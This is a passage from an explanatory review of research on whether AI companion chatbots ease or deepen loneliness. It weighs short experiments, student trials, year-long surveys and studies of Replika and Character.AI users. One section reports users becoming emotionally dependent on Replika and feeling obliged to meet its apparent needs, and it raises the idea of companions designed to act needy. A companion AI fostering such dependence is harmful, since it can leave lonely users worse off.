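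In the working paper, the researchers concluded that companions reduce loneliness at least on the scale of a day and a week. The journal version, as quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review, refers instead to reducing "momentary feelings of loneliness" over the same periods. A week of momentary relief can still help someone who has just moved to a new city and expects to make friends. Longer trials have been less encouraging. In the two-week trial described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence daily journal.

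De Freitas and colleagues also found that lonelier people benefited more, but some of that pattern would appear even if the chats did nothing. People who rate themselves as unusually lonely tend to be closer to their own average a little later, and someone who starts with a loneliness score of 5 out of 100 has almost no room to improve.

All the participants in these experiments came from American online panels, and the researchers didn't select them for being lonely. The researchers also used their own chatbot, which they designed to be caring and friendly. De Freitas and colleagues warn that apps built for other purposes might not have the same effect, and De Freitas has noticed that some commercial companions are more exciting than attentive. The experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old models. Newer ones may hold better conversations, but these experiments can't show whether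 they relieve loneliness more.

### People expect less than they get

De Freitas and colleagues think low expectations may keep lonely people from seeking out AI companions, even if companions help. Before the 15-minute experiment began, participants predicted how they would feel afterwards on a scale from definitely less lonely to definitely more lonely, which also took account of how connected they expected to feel. People assigned to the chatbot predicted 43.6 and later reported 34.5, underestimating the benefit by about nine points. Those who talked to a person predicted 36.3 and reported 32.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had expected a human to help more than a chatbot, but the two groups felt much the same afterwards.

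YouTube viewers made the same mistake, underestimating the effect of their activity by about eight points, almost as much as the chatbot users did. People may be bad at predicting how a pleasant 15 minutes alone with a screen will make them feel.

The gap had narrowed by the time of the week-long experiment. A separate group of 246 people read about the daily chats and predicted an average drop of 4.4 points per session, while users reported a drop of 5.9. The difference was significant over the whole week but not on any single day. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT had raised people's expectations in the meantime.

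Expectations matter to the argument from availability because a companion can't help someone who never opens it. Wenger and colleagues found a similar reluctance when their participants kept choosing human replies, then rated them lower than the AI ones. This reluctance may be fading. Before the 2023 experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 42 people how they used technology to cope with loneliness, and nobody mentioned an AI companion. The Elon University survey found that by May 2026, chatting with AI to feel less alone was no longer rare.

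## The case that AI companions fail to relieve loneliness or deepen it

Elizabeth Dunn, a psychology professor at the University of British Columbia, has found in her own experiments that people often feel better straight after talking to a chatbot. But in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, she says that momentary relief is the easy part to test, and that it doesn't mean chatbots are good for people over the long term. Dunigan Folk, her former graduate student, and Ruo-Ning Li, a doctoral student in psychology at the same university, take a similar view.

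The milder version of this case is that companions don't relieve loneliness for long. In a two-week student trial led by Li, a supportive chatbot did no better than a daily journal, although she had expected it to help about as much as texting a fellow student. The stronger version is that turning to chatbots for company can make people lonelier. Li's trial doesn't support that claim, and according to UBC, the researchers caution that the trial doesn't show chatbots to be harmful. The evidence for the stronger claim comes mainly from a year of surveys by Folk and Dunn.

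### Giving as well as receiving

Li suspects that chatbots fall short because users can get a lot from them but "never have the chance to give something back". She argues that feeling you matter to other people makes you less lonely, that this feeling comes partly from caring for them, and that a chatbot needs no care. If all three claims are true, a chatbot's support lacks something that friendship supplies, however warm its replies are.

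Suppose a colleague phones Marta at eleven at night, in tears about her mother. Marta loses an hour's sleep, but she learns that someone in distress thought of calling her. Her AI companion can also start a conversation, but never because it needs her.

The link between mattering and loneliness is strong but hard to interpret. *No Laughing Matter*, a study of humour and loneliness, uses a definition from Rosenberg and McCullough: people matter when others depend on them, are interested in them and care what happens to them. It cites a correlation of −0.65 between mattering and loneliness, so people who feel they matter less are usually lonelier. The correlation is so strong that the two words might describe the same thing, in which case mattering can't do much to explain loneliness. *The Double Jeopardy of Feeling Lonely and Unimportant* also found a strong link, but the researchers surveyed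 people only once and couldn't tell whether either feeling caused the other. The definition is also a problem for Li, because only the part about dependence requires anyone to need you, and a companion can easily seem interested and concerned.

There is better evidence that giving care reduces loneliness. *The effects of volunteering on loneliness among lonely older adults* (2025) notes that most earlier trials of volunteering had relied on people's own reports of how much they did. It introduces a Hong Kong trial that gave participants a definite job, and Jiang, Yeung and colleagues report the results in *Prosocial Engagement Reduces Loneliness Among Older Adults* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned 375 people aged 50 to 70 either to volunteer or to attend a psychoeducation group. After training, the volunteers spent two hours a week for six months phoning poor people over 65 who lived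 alone without internet access. At six months the volunteers were less lonely on two standard scales, with medium to large effects. At twelve months the benefit remained only among those who still volunteered for more than two hours a week.

This is good evidence that the programme worked, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from giving. The volunteers also gained a routine, some training and regular conversations with another person. The twelve-month result is weaker evidence because people chose whether to continue, and those who were enjoying it had more reason to.

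In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) agree with Li that chatbots don't need care. They argue that chatbots have no tangible needs and make only superficial requests, so users miss the benefits of supporting a partner and making sacrifices for them. Among humans, people who give support may even live longer. They add that being chosen by someone selective is especially rewarding, and that a companion can't offer this experience. In one experiment they describe, people talked for 20 minutes with a Replika chatbot, a person online or a person face to face. The chatbot conversations were the most positive in tone, but people liked the human partners more.

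Some users nevertheless feel needed. Laestadius (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, examined 582 posts about mental health from an online forum for Replika users and found people who felt that the chatbot had needs and emotions they must attend to. If a user can feel heard by a chatbot that doesn't actually hear her, she can presumably also feel needed by it, and feel that she matters, even though it needs no care. However, Laestadius describes this sense of obligation as part of an emotional dependence that harmed users. Developers could supply what Li says is missing by making companions act needy, but lonely people might well be worse off.

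Reciprocity may not explain the result of the student trial. Students responded with less empathy to the chatbot than to one another, which is consistent with Li's argument. But in an interview with Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li mentions other differences. The human partners were also new to university, so they could truthfully say that they were homesick too. They could also introduce each other to friends, and about a third of the pairs swapped contact details. Any of these differences might explain the result, and the trial had no group in which students could receive support from a person but not return it.

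### Therapists and diaries

Therapy clients aren't expected to return the attention they receive, and people who write in a diary don't even get a reply. If either group feels better afterward, giving care can't be essential to getting help.

The Hong Kong programme somewhat supports this reply, because the people who received the calls were in roughly the client's position. Volunteers taught some of them mindfulness and encouraged others to take up rewarding and meaningful activities, a method called behavioural activation. 2 Minute Medicine's *A telephone based intervention reduced loneliness and improved well being* notes that both methods have been shown to reduce loneliness. The recipients might have given the volunteers something too, at least a sense of being useful, but the calls didn't require it.

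Li accepts much of this. She told Hepburn that AI can be beneficial in one-directional relationships such as therapy, and that she objects to using it in place of human relationships. Therapy can also reduce loneliness by changing what the client does between sessions. Someone who joins a choir because of behavioural activation may soon have people who would miss her if she didn't turn up. Dunn has tested whether a chatbot can encourage human contact in a similar way. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have, and half of them prepared for it with a chatbot. Those who did were more likely to have the conversation than people who had used AI for something irrelevant.

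The diary is a weaker example, because writing something down may make a person less upset without making them less lonely. Conversations with chatbots can also affect mood and loneliness differently. In Li's trial, the chatbot improved students' negative moods more than journaling did, but it didn't reduce loneliness any more than journaling.

The reciprocity argument is therefore a good reason to think a companion can't do everything a friend does. But people can benefit from support they never return, so a companion could still relieve some loneliness. The argument also doesn't explain why a companion would make anyone lonelier, because lacking one benefit of friendship doesn't by itself make a relationship harmful.

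### Social junk food

Folk uses a comparison with food to explain how something pleasant could do harm. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, he says chatbots could be like "social junk food", which feels good at the time but may not nourish people as human relationships do. Dunn compares them to potato chips, and Li compares them to candy. Yutong Zhang, a Stanford researcher, calls AI companionship a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*.

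In this comparison, loneliness is like hunger, an unpleasant feeling that prompts people to get what they need. A bag of chips takes away hunger for an hour, but the person still needs a proper meal. Similarly, talking to an AI companion might take away the lonely feeling but leave the person without anyone who knows and relies on them. That would fit the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, in which loneliness fell during each chat and had mostly returned by the next.

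An AI companion might leave a person's loneliness unchanged, or it might deepen it by reducing their desire for human company. In the first case, Marta is as lonely in June as she would have been without her companion. In the second, she turns down a colleague's invitation because she has already had a pleasant conversation with the companion that evening, and by June she is lonelier. Folk is referring to the second possibility when he describes a trade-off in which people talk to AI instead of a person who "would have been a lot more rewarding". His argument depends on AI conversations replacing human ones, and on a person being available to talk to.

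Dunn makes allowance for people who have nobody. She says that someone who is starving and has only chips should eat them, and that turning to a chatbot isn't a terrible idea for someone really deprived of companionship. De Freitas could agree with nearly all of that, but they differ over what happens to people who have other options or who keep using the companion after their circumstances improve. Dunn regards the companion's effect on severely lonely people as an open question.

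The junk-food comparison is imperfect because loneliness is a feeling. A doctor can find a vitamin deficiency in someone who feels well fed, but a person whose companion leaves her content all day, every day, isn't lonely, even if she is isolated. The comparison works best when the relief wears off and the person feels lonely again.

People also don't necessarily want to talk to AI companions more over time. Smith and colleagues cite a two-week study of new Replika users whose daily conversations fell from 20 minutes on the first day to about 10 from the third day onwards. The participants had little experience of chatbots and perhaps little need for one, so lonelier users may behave differently.

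### A year of surveys

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the 2,149 participants had an average age of 40, and half lived in the UK, 28% in the US, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia. The researchers surveyed them four times at four-month intervals, and 979 completed all four surveys.

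Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes over the past four months. Those purposes included regular social conversation and companionship, but also advice on life decisions. The study therefore covers chatbots in general, and someone who asked ChatGPT whether to change jobs could count as a social user. Between 26% and 30% of participants reported some social use in each survey. Participants also rated how emotionally isolated from other people they had felt over the same four months, and answered questions about their overall social connection.

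A single survey can show that lonely people use chatbots more, but not which came first. Repeated surveys allow a better comparison. Take two people who feel equally isolated in January, one of whom uses a chatbot more than the other. If the heavier user tends to be more isolated by May, across many such pairs, then chatbot use predicts later isolation. Researchers can also run the comparison the other way, taking people who use chatbots equally in January and checking whether the more isolated ones use them more by May. In its simplest form the method amounts to two equations:

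isolation in May = *a* × isolation in January + *b* × chatbot use in January

chatbot use in May = *c* × chatbot use in January + *d* × isolation in January

Here *a* and *c* measure how much people stay the same over time. If *b* is above zero, more chatbot use goes with more isolation later, and if *d* is above zero, more isolation goes with more chatbot use later. Both can be true. Some versions of the method also compare each person with their own usual level, so that lasting differences between people, such as shyness, don't distort the result.

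Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice for *Living with AI Companions*, which left only one interval to examine. They acknowledge that two surveys cannot fully capture how companionship and well-being affect each other, and they recommend three or more. Folk and Dunn used four surveys, which gave them three intervals.

On the question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people whose social use of chatbots had increased tended to feel more isolated four months after that. On the broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a fall in connection.

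Dunn's explanation is that social connection is more stable than feelings of isolation and closer to a person's self-image, which a chatbot is unlikely to reshape in a few months. That is plausible, but the result for isolation could also be a fluke. It depends on a single question, and answers to single questions are usually noisier than scores that combine several. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots is better supported, because it appeared on both measures.

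The study's abstract doesn't include figures for how much isolation rises with a given rise in chatbot use. Folk told 404 Media that chatbot use had a small effect on later isolation, and that isolation had an effect of similar size on later chatbot use. He said the pattern suggested a negative feedback loop but warned against calling it a "spiral".

Arithmetic supports his warning. If both effects were, for illustration, 0.1 standard deviations, someone whose isolation rose by one standard deviation would use chatbots 0.1 standard deviations more four months later. That extra use would raise their isolation by only 0.01 standard deviations after another four months, so the loop would fade out.

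Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. In exploratory work, researchers look for patterns instead of committing to a particular test before they see the results, so they are more likely to find something by chance. Two measures and two directions make four tests. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. Three of the four passed, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, but it could still explain the one result that suggests harm.

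### Do lonely people simply seek out chatbots?

The main objection to the claim of harm is reverse causation. People may use chatbots because they are lonely. Folk and Dunn's results confirm that this happens, so a survey that finds chatbot users are lonelier than other people is very weak evidence that chatbots cause harm.

Their design partly addresses the objection. It accounts for how isolated people already were, so the later rise in isolation can't be explained just by lonely people being more likely to use chatbots. But it can't rule out that something else made people both use chatbots more and become lonelier. Folk made this point himself when he warned against the word "spiral".

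Suppose Marta's one good friend in Leeds moves away in April, and Marta starts talking to a chatbot that month. In May, when a survey asks about the past four months, she reports some chatbot use and only moderate isolation, because she had a friend for three of those months. In September she reports a great deal of isolation. The data then show chatbot use followed by a rise in isolation, although the friend's departure caused both and the chatbot may have helped.

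The researchers checked for some explanations of this kind by asking whether participants had moved, gone through a breakup, started a steady relationship or become a parent. These events were not followed by increased chatbot use, which makes them less likely to explain the results. A friend's move, a slow falling-out or the onset of depression could still explain them.

Descriptions of the study sometimes leave out this uncertainty. The abstract says that chatbot use "predicted" loneliness, while the Association for Psychological Science's article says at one point that increased use "led to" isolation.

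Random assignment would help rule out other causes of loneliness, such as a friend moving away. Zhao and colleagues cite Folk and Dunn's study as research that can't separate the effects of AI from existing differences. In their own randomised experiment, some participants gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Two weeks after the ban ended, they were still less lonely than the comparison group, by 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. This is stronger evidence that using AI can add to loneliness. But relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected, so most participants were giving up a tool for work and information rather than a companion.

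## The case that the effect depends on who uses the companion and how

The short experiments and the year of surveys conflict less if companions relieve loneliness for some people and deepen it for others. The average effect would then be a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to use a companion. Some researchers who take this view think companions are most useful to people who already have friends, while others expect the greatest benefit for people who have nobody.

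### How an average can hide two effects

A moderator is a trait or circumstance that changes the size or direction of an effect. A mediator, such as belonging in the Durham account, is a step between cause and effect. Living alone could be a moderator, because a companion may help people who live alone more than others but doesn't change whether they live alone. Bahar's view that companions are particularly helpful for state loneliness implies that how long the loneliness has lasted is also a moderator.

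Suppose researchers give a companion app to 100 people, 50 with close friends nearby and 50 without. After two months, loneliness has fallen by 4 points on the 20-to-80 scale among those with friends and risen by 4 points among those without. The average change is zero, so the app seems to do nothing, although it affected both groups. A second team that recruits 80 people with friends and 20 without will find an average fall of 2.4 points from the same app. Studies can therefore disagree only because they recruited different people.

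To test for a moderator, researchers add a product term to a regression:

loneliness = *a* + *b* × companion use + *c* × social ties + *d* × (companion use × social ties)

The association between companion use and loneliness is then *b* + *d* × social ties. If *d* is zero, the association is the same however many friends a person has.

### A survey of Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three of its chatbots. By August 2026 the study had appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers measured well-being rather than loneliness alone, averaging participants' answers to six questions, one each on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. To measure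 social networks, they asked how many relatives and how many friends each person could talk to about private matters.

The researchers identified companionship use in three ways, with very different results. When people had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their relationship with their chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". The researchers also paid 237 participants for their chat histories, 4,664 sessions in total, and used language models to summarise and classify them. Of these participants, 92.9% had at least one companionship-oriented conversation.

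People who mainly wanted companionship had lower well-being than people who used Character.AI just as intensively for other reasons (β = −0.48). The association was also negative when the researchers identified companionship use from people's own descriptions (−0.32) or from the share of companionship sessions in the donated chats (−0.27). The association shrank to −0.22 in a model that controlled for the size of people's networks instead of how intensively they used chatbots. Zhang and colleagues label the coefficients standardised, but intercepts of about 4.5 suggest that well-being was left on its original scale, so 0.48 may mean about half a point rather than half a standard deviation.

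The gap in well-being between companionship users and others was also wider among people who used the chatbots intensively (an interaction of −0.31). Among people with other motives, well-being was 0.30 higher with each step up in intensity. Among companionship users, the difference was roughly zero (0.30 − 0.31). The gap therefore widened because well-being was higher among the other heavy users, and the coefficients don't support the idea that heavy companionship use goes with feeling worse.

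The pattern is clearer for self-disclosure, the sharing of personal thoughts and feelings. Among people with other motives, those who disclosed more to a companion had slightly higher well-being (0.08), but among companionship users they had lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Confiding in other people usually goes with better well-being. The interactions with intensity and self-disclosure both depend on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main reason. Neither was significant when the researchers used people's own descriptions, and the interaction with intensity wasn't significant in the donated chats either.

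### Small social networks

Users with fewer confidants were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots (β = −0.03), and they disclosed more to them (β = −0.10). The first coefficient seems to mean that a user whose network of confidants was one standard deviation smaller was about three percentage points more likely to name companionship. Single users, however, were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use chatbots mainly for companionship.

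Zhang and colleagues also used the survey to test directly whether companionship use is worse for isolated people, and they found no evidence that it is. The interaction between companionship use and network size was 0.07 (*p* = 0.51), and the data favoured a model without it by about 6.5 to 1. With the margin of error, the estimate ranges from −0.14 to 0.28, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

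Network size and the intensity of chatbot use for any purpose interacted significantly (−0.11). Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefits of human ties. The interaction also means that intensive use was most strongly associated with higher well-being among people with few ties. The coefficient for intensity was about 0.36 at one standard deviation below the average network size, compared with 0.14 at one standard deviation above it. This is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's account, which links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being.

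A news brief from Stanford (2026) goes further, reporting that users with limited networks "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots". The researchers surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether anyone felt lonelier afterwards. Distress may equally have led people to confide in a chatbot. Of the conversations with the most self-disclosure, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. The survey also left out everyone who had stopped using Character.AI, whether because it had helped enough or not at all. Zhang and colleagues carried out two surveys a year apart, which give better evidence about what comes first.

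### Practice for some, a substitute for others

In September 2026, *Nature Human Behaviour* published "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" by Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University, Zhang Renwen of Nanyang Technological University and Liu Nan of Duke-NUS Medical School. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), a blog post that quotes the researchers' press release, describes the paper as a framework that organises existing evidence rather than a new experiment.

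The Singapore researchers expect a "rich-get-richer" pattern. People with strong family ties and friendships use a companion to supplement them, for instance by rehearsing a difficult conversation or managing stress until a friend is free. People who are isolated or have little access to mental health care are more likely to use it in place of human contact. They then get less practice with people and may become worse at dealing with them, which the researchers call social deskilling. As being with people becomes harder, the companion becomes more attractive.

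Marta could be on either side of this divide at different times. In May, with two friends in Leeds, she might use the companion to work out how to tell one of them that a joke had hurt her. In January she had nobody to have that conversation with, so practising it would have been pointless. In this argument, the effect depends on a person's current circumstances as well as lasting traits such as shyness.

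There is a precedent in research on internet use. According to SmarterArticles, Robert Kraut and colleagues reported in 2002 that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. Kraut also worked on the Character.AI survey, which did not find the equivalent pattern for companionship use. Comparing companions to the early internet could understate the danger, because early chat rooms had other people in them.

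Even if using chatbots for companionship harmed everyone equally, it could widen the gap in well-being between isolated and connected people, because isolated people are more likely to use chatbots that way. The Character.AI figures suggest that this effect would be small. People whose social networks are one standard deviation smaller are three percentage points more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. If that use lowered well-being by 0.48, the extra use would lower their average well-being by 0.03 × 0.48, or about 0.014. Their well-being is about 0.5 lower overall, so companionship use would explain roughly 3% of the gap. This calculation leaves out any slow loss of social skills, which the Singapore researchers would need several years of evidence to show. It also leaves out how likely isolated people are to join Character.AI.

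### Reddit posts before and after Replika

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts over a much longer period than most experiments cover. They found 3,451 people who had used phrases such as "my Replika" on a forum about Replika, and collected everything each had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. For comparison, they collected posts from people who discussed general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, people who discussed voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who didn't post about AI assistants.

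The researchers matched Replika users with people who had previously posted about as often, used similar words and shown similar signs of distress, then compared how much each group changed. If the share of posts that sounded lonely rose from 2% to 5% among Replika users and from 2% to 3% among their matches, the estimated effect would be two percentage points, because one point of the three-point rise would probably have happened without Replika. The researchers identified lonely-sounding posts using software they had trained on posts from a forum for lonely people. In tests, the software was right about 90% of the time.

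After people began posting about Replika, their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups. They also expressed more grief and wrote with more "interpersonal focus". Researchers often treat that focus as a good sign, but it may not be one here, because a user who writes that "she" teased him may mean his Replika.

Like Folk and Dunn's surveys, this design can't rule out that some other event, such as losing a partner, both led people to the app and made them lonelier. The date of someone's first post also may not be the date they first used the app. And because a forum about companions encourages people to discuss being lonely, some of the increase could come from people describing loneliness they already felt.

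Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 American users of companion apps, most of whom were at least somewhat lonely. Interviewees described emotional validation, a safe place to express themselves and a chance to practise social situations, but also over-reliance and withdrawal from other people. The researchers mapped these accounts onto a model of how human relationships develop, from initiation through escalation to bonding, and concluded that the risks change as the relationship deepens. The interviews suggest that a companion's effect may depend on the stage the relationship has reached as well as on who the user is, though 18 volunteers can't show how common the benefits or harms are.

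### Do the most isolated people have the most to gain?

Psychologists call the opposite conjecture social compensation. Someone with no one to talk to has more unmet need than someone with five confidants, so the same conversation might help them more. Dunn leaves this possibility open, and the neuroscientist Allison Sekuler is more hopeful about older people. In an interview reported in *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (Desai, 2026), she said that AI is not a perfect substitute for human company but can supplement it and offer an alternative to people who live alone.

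Some younger users fit this description too. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 survey in which Bethanie Maples and colleagues found that 90% of 1,006 students who used Replika reported loneliness. Thirty of the students said, without being asked, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Even if only some of them were right, an average for the whole group would hide the most important benefit.

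The most direct support for social compensation comes from a survey in Guangzhou, China. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over, of whom 168 had used AI for company, emotional expression or reassurance in the previous three months. Many used general-purpose assistants, since the questionnaire listed Doubao, DeepSeek and Kimi. The researchers measured loneliness on the three-item UCLA scale, which is scored from 3 to 9, and human connectedness on a scale from 0 to 30.

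Users were less lonely than non-users of similar age, income, health and living arrangements. Contrary to the rich-get-richer pattern, the difference was largest among people with the fewest ties. It was 1.61 points at the lower quartile of connectedness, 1.14 at the median and 0.67 at the upper quartile.

These differences are suspiciously large. A difference of 1.61 points is almost a full standard deviation of loneliness in the sample (1.67 points), and about ten times the effect that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI assistants. Older people who were already less lonely may have been more curious about new technology, or may have had grandchildren who showed them how to use it. Well-connected people also tend to score near the bottom of the loneliness scale, which leaves less room for users and non-users to differ. The researchers recruited through health centres and community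 activities, so they probably missed people who rarely leave home, the group the conjecture is mainly about.

Chen and colleagues also asked the 168 users about emotional dependence, such as feeling unsettled when the AI was unavailable. Each additional point of dependence on a five-point scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even among people who used AI equally often. Using a companion and depending on one may therefore have opposite associations with loneliness. But lonelier people may become more dependent, and the researchers could not tell which came first.

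The results from Guangzhou and from Character.AI conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies made different comparisons. Chen and colleagues compared companionship users with people who didn't use AI for company, including some who used no AI at all. Everyone in the American survey used Character.AI, so it compared companionship users with people who used the app for entertainment or other reasons. The Americans were also mostly under 36. A companion could be better than nothing for a 75-year-old widower, while using one for company could be a sign of trouble in a 20-year-old student whose classmates use the same app for fun.

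### Trials with older adults

Randomised trials could settle whether companions help older people, but the existing ones are small and mostly involve robots. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight trials with 611 participants. Depression fell slightly (an effect size of −0.25). Only three trials measured loneliness. One tested a conversational voice system used at least twice a day for 12 weeks, another a companion robot in weekly group sessions, and the third a socially assistive robot over two weeks.

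The combined effect on loneliness was −0.67, which would be a sizeable improvement, but the margin of error ran from −2.57 to 1.23, so the true average could be anything from an enormous benefit to a serious harm. Results also varied across the three trials far more than chance would explain. Differences between users, such as how isolated they were, could explain this variation, but so could differences between the devices.

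Smaller studies have focused on people who live alone. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 of them, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more among those who received the robot. In interviews, participants credited both the robot's company and the return of a daily routine, which a pet or a regular class might also provide. The review also describes a study of a robot called Hyodol, in which loneliness fell in some groups of users, but not by enough to rule out chance.

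Some of the benefit may come from the people users reach through the technology. Bennett (2026), in *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness*, describes a study by Valerie Jones at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone used an Amazon Echo, a voice assistant, for at least half an hour a day. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, and fell more among those whose device had a screen for video calls. One participant, Richard, was happy the day he used his to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time, which is evidence for the benefit of video calls rather than artificial company.

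There is even less evidence about chatbots themselves. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Align With Person‐Centred Principles in Mental Health Nursing?* includes a Chinese study of people over 60 that suggested ChatGPT might help about as much as mindfulness in the short term, but only four people completed the ChatGPT programme and eight completed the mindfulness one. In a month-long test described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care*, eight people with early dementia liked the novelty of a companion built on GPT-4 but stressed that it couldn't replace human contact.

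To find out whether isolated people benefit more, researchers would have to randomise both isolated and well-connected people and compare the two effects. A trial needs about 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.25 standard deviations, but about 2,000 for the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between the effects in two equal halves of the sample. Each half gives a less precise estimate, and the comparison combines the errors of both. If the difference were as large as the one between the upper and lower quartiles in Guangzhou, about 400 people would be enough. The largest trial that Gou and colleagues found had 142 participants.

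## Does relief after a conversation add up over weeks?

Both sides of this dispute accept that a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for a while. In Li's student trial, a chatbot did no better than a journal, but she told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after the interaction. She and De Freitas disagree about how much that relief matters later. Momentary relief is a fall in loneliness during a chat or soon after it. Cumulative relief is a fall in the loneliness a person returns to between chats, and it is the kind a chronically lonely person most needs. A companion could provide momentary relief every day for months without providing any cumulative relief.

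### Five evenings with a companion

Here is how Marta might rate her loneliness, out of 100, before and after talking to her companion on five evenings.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 60 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| After the chat | 52 | 52 | 51 | 53 | 52 |

Each chat lowers Marta's loneliness, by eight points on average, but she is as lonely when she opens the app on Friday as she was on Monday. A researcher could correctly report either that the companion reduces loneliness, by averaging the daily drops, or that it doesn't, by comparing her scores from before each chat.

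Whether relief builds up depends on how much of it survives until the next chat. If each chat lowers loneliness by *r* points, and a fraction *k* of any relief is still there a day later, the starting score eventually settles below its original level by

*r* × *k* / (1 − *k*)

If each conversation lowers Marta's loneliness score by eight points and none of that relief lasts until the next evening, her starting score stays the same. If a tenth of the relief lasts, her starting score eventually settles about 0.9 points lower, and if half lasts, it settles eight points lower. So the relief can last well into the night and still make almost no difference to how she feels the following evening. The results of the week-long experiment by De Freitas and colleagues looked much like Marta's table. Loneliness fell in every session, but there was no sign that chat users started the next one less lonely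 than people who never chatted.

The starting level could also fall because of what happens between chats. If a conversation gives Marta the courage to accept an invitation, she may be less lonely on Friday even though the relief from each chat wore off within the hour.

Relief that never accumulates still has some value. If it lasts two hours, Marta gets two easier hours every evening, and her average over 16 waking hours falls by one point.### Sam, a fellow student or a journal

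Li and her colleagues designed their trial to look for lasting change. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another first-year student, text a chatbot called Sam, or write one sentence about their day. The trial ran for 14 days on Discord, a messaging app. The students filled in the UCLA scale beforehand and again on day 15, so the second score didn't depend on how they felt right after a chat. Students in the two texting groups had to send at least one meaningful message a day. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that both groups averaged eight to ten.

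Sam was a serious attempt at a good companion. Li told Hepburn that the team instructed it to behave like a perfect roommate who always listens and doesn't judge. It validated students' feelings, responded warmly to their good news and used emojis as a first-year student might. Computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania gave it a memory, so it could bring up something a student had mentioned earlier, such as a barbecue. This design closely matches what Bahar's team call synthetic mindfulness, but that term refers to the user's perception, so the design doesn't guarantee that students experienced it.

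Only the students who texted a peer became less lonely. They also felt less isolated and were in a better mood overall, while Sam's users improved on neither. However, negative mood was lower after a chat with Sam than after journaling. Li calls this a "digital painkiller" because it eased the symptom for a while without reducing loneliness.

UBC's announcement doesn't include the size of the peer group's improvement, so it is hard to tell how much difference two weeks of texting made to anyone's life. The result for Sam also doesn't rule out a small benefit. With about 99 students in each group, a simple comparison of final scores has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but only about a 30% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Adjusting for starting scores would improve those chances. The peer group also provides less information than the same number of independent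 students would, because when two students get on well, both of their scores are likely to fall.

Li reports that the peer group ended up significantly less lonely than the journal writers, while Sam's users did not. This doesn't establish a significant difference between the peer group and Sam's users, which would need its own test.

The researchers also had a GPT model rate the empathy and engagement in about 2,000 daily conversations, to check whether Sam had been as supportive as they intended. Sam scored substantially higher on both than the human partners, so it is unlikely to have failed because its messages were cold. However, the students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards a peer, a difference Li uses in the argument about reciprocity.

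Some of the difference might appear even if reciprocity had nothing to do with loneliness. A homesick student gives her partner something to sympathise with, which a chatbot designed to be cheerful and supportive may rarely do. The ratings may also favour Sam, because one language model rated another's sympathetic phrases. A student who replies "me too" might score poorly for empathy even if that reply was exactly what the other student needed.

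After the two weeks, the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week. A third of the peer group carried on, compared with 14% of Sam's users and 3% of the journal writers. More people went back to Sam than to the journal, although neither had reduced loneliness. Returning to a chatbot is therefore poor evidence that it relieves loneliness, and so are the usage figures that companies cite.

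Petrova mentions two limits. The peers met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which may have helped them trust each other, and Sam's users had no equivalent. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, which left them little room to improve. The peer group improved anyway, so this can't fully explain Sam's result, but it still makes the trial a weak guide to what Sam would do for someone who is lonely most of the time.

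### Three weeks with Replika

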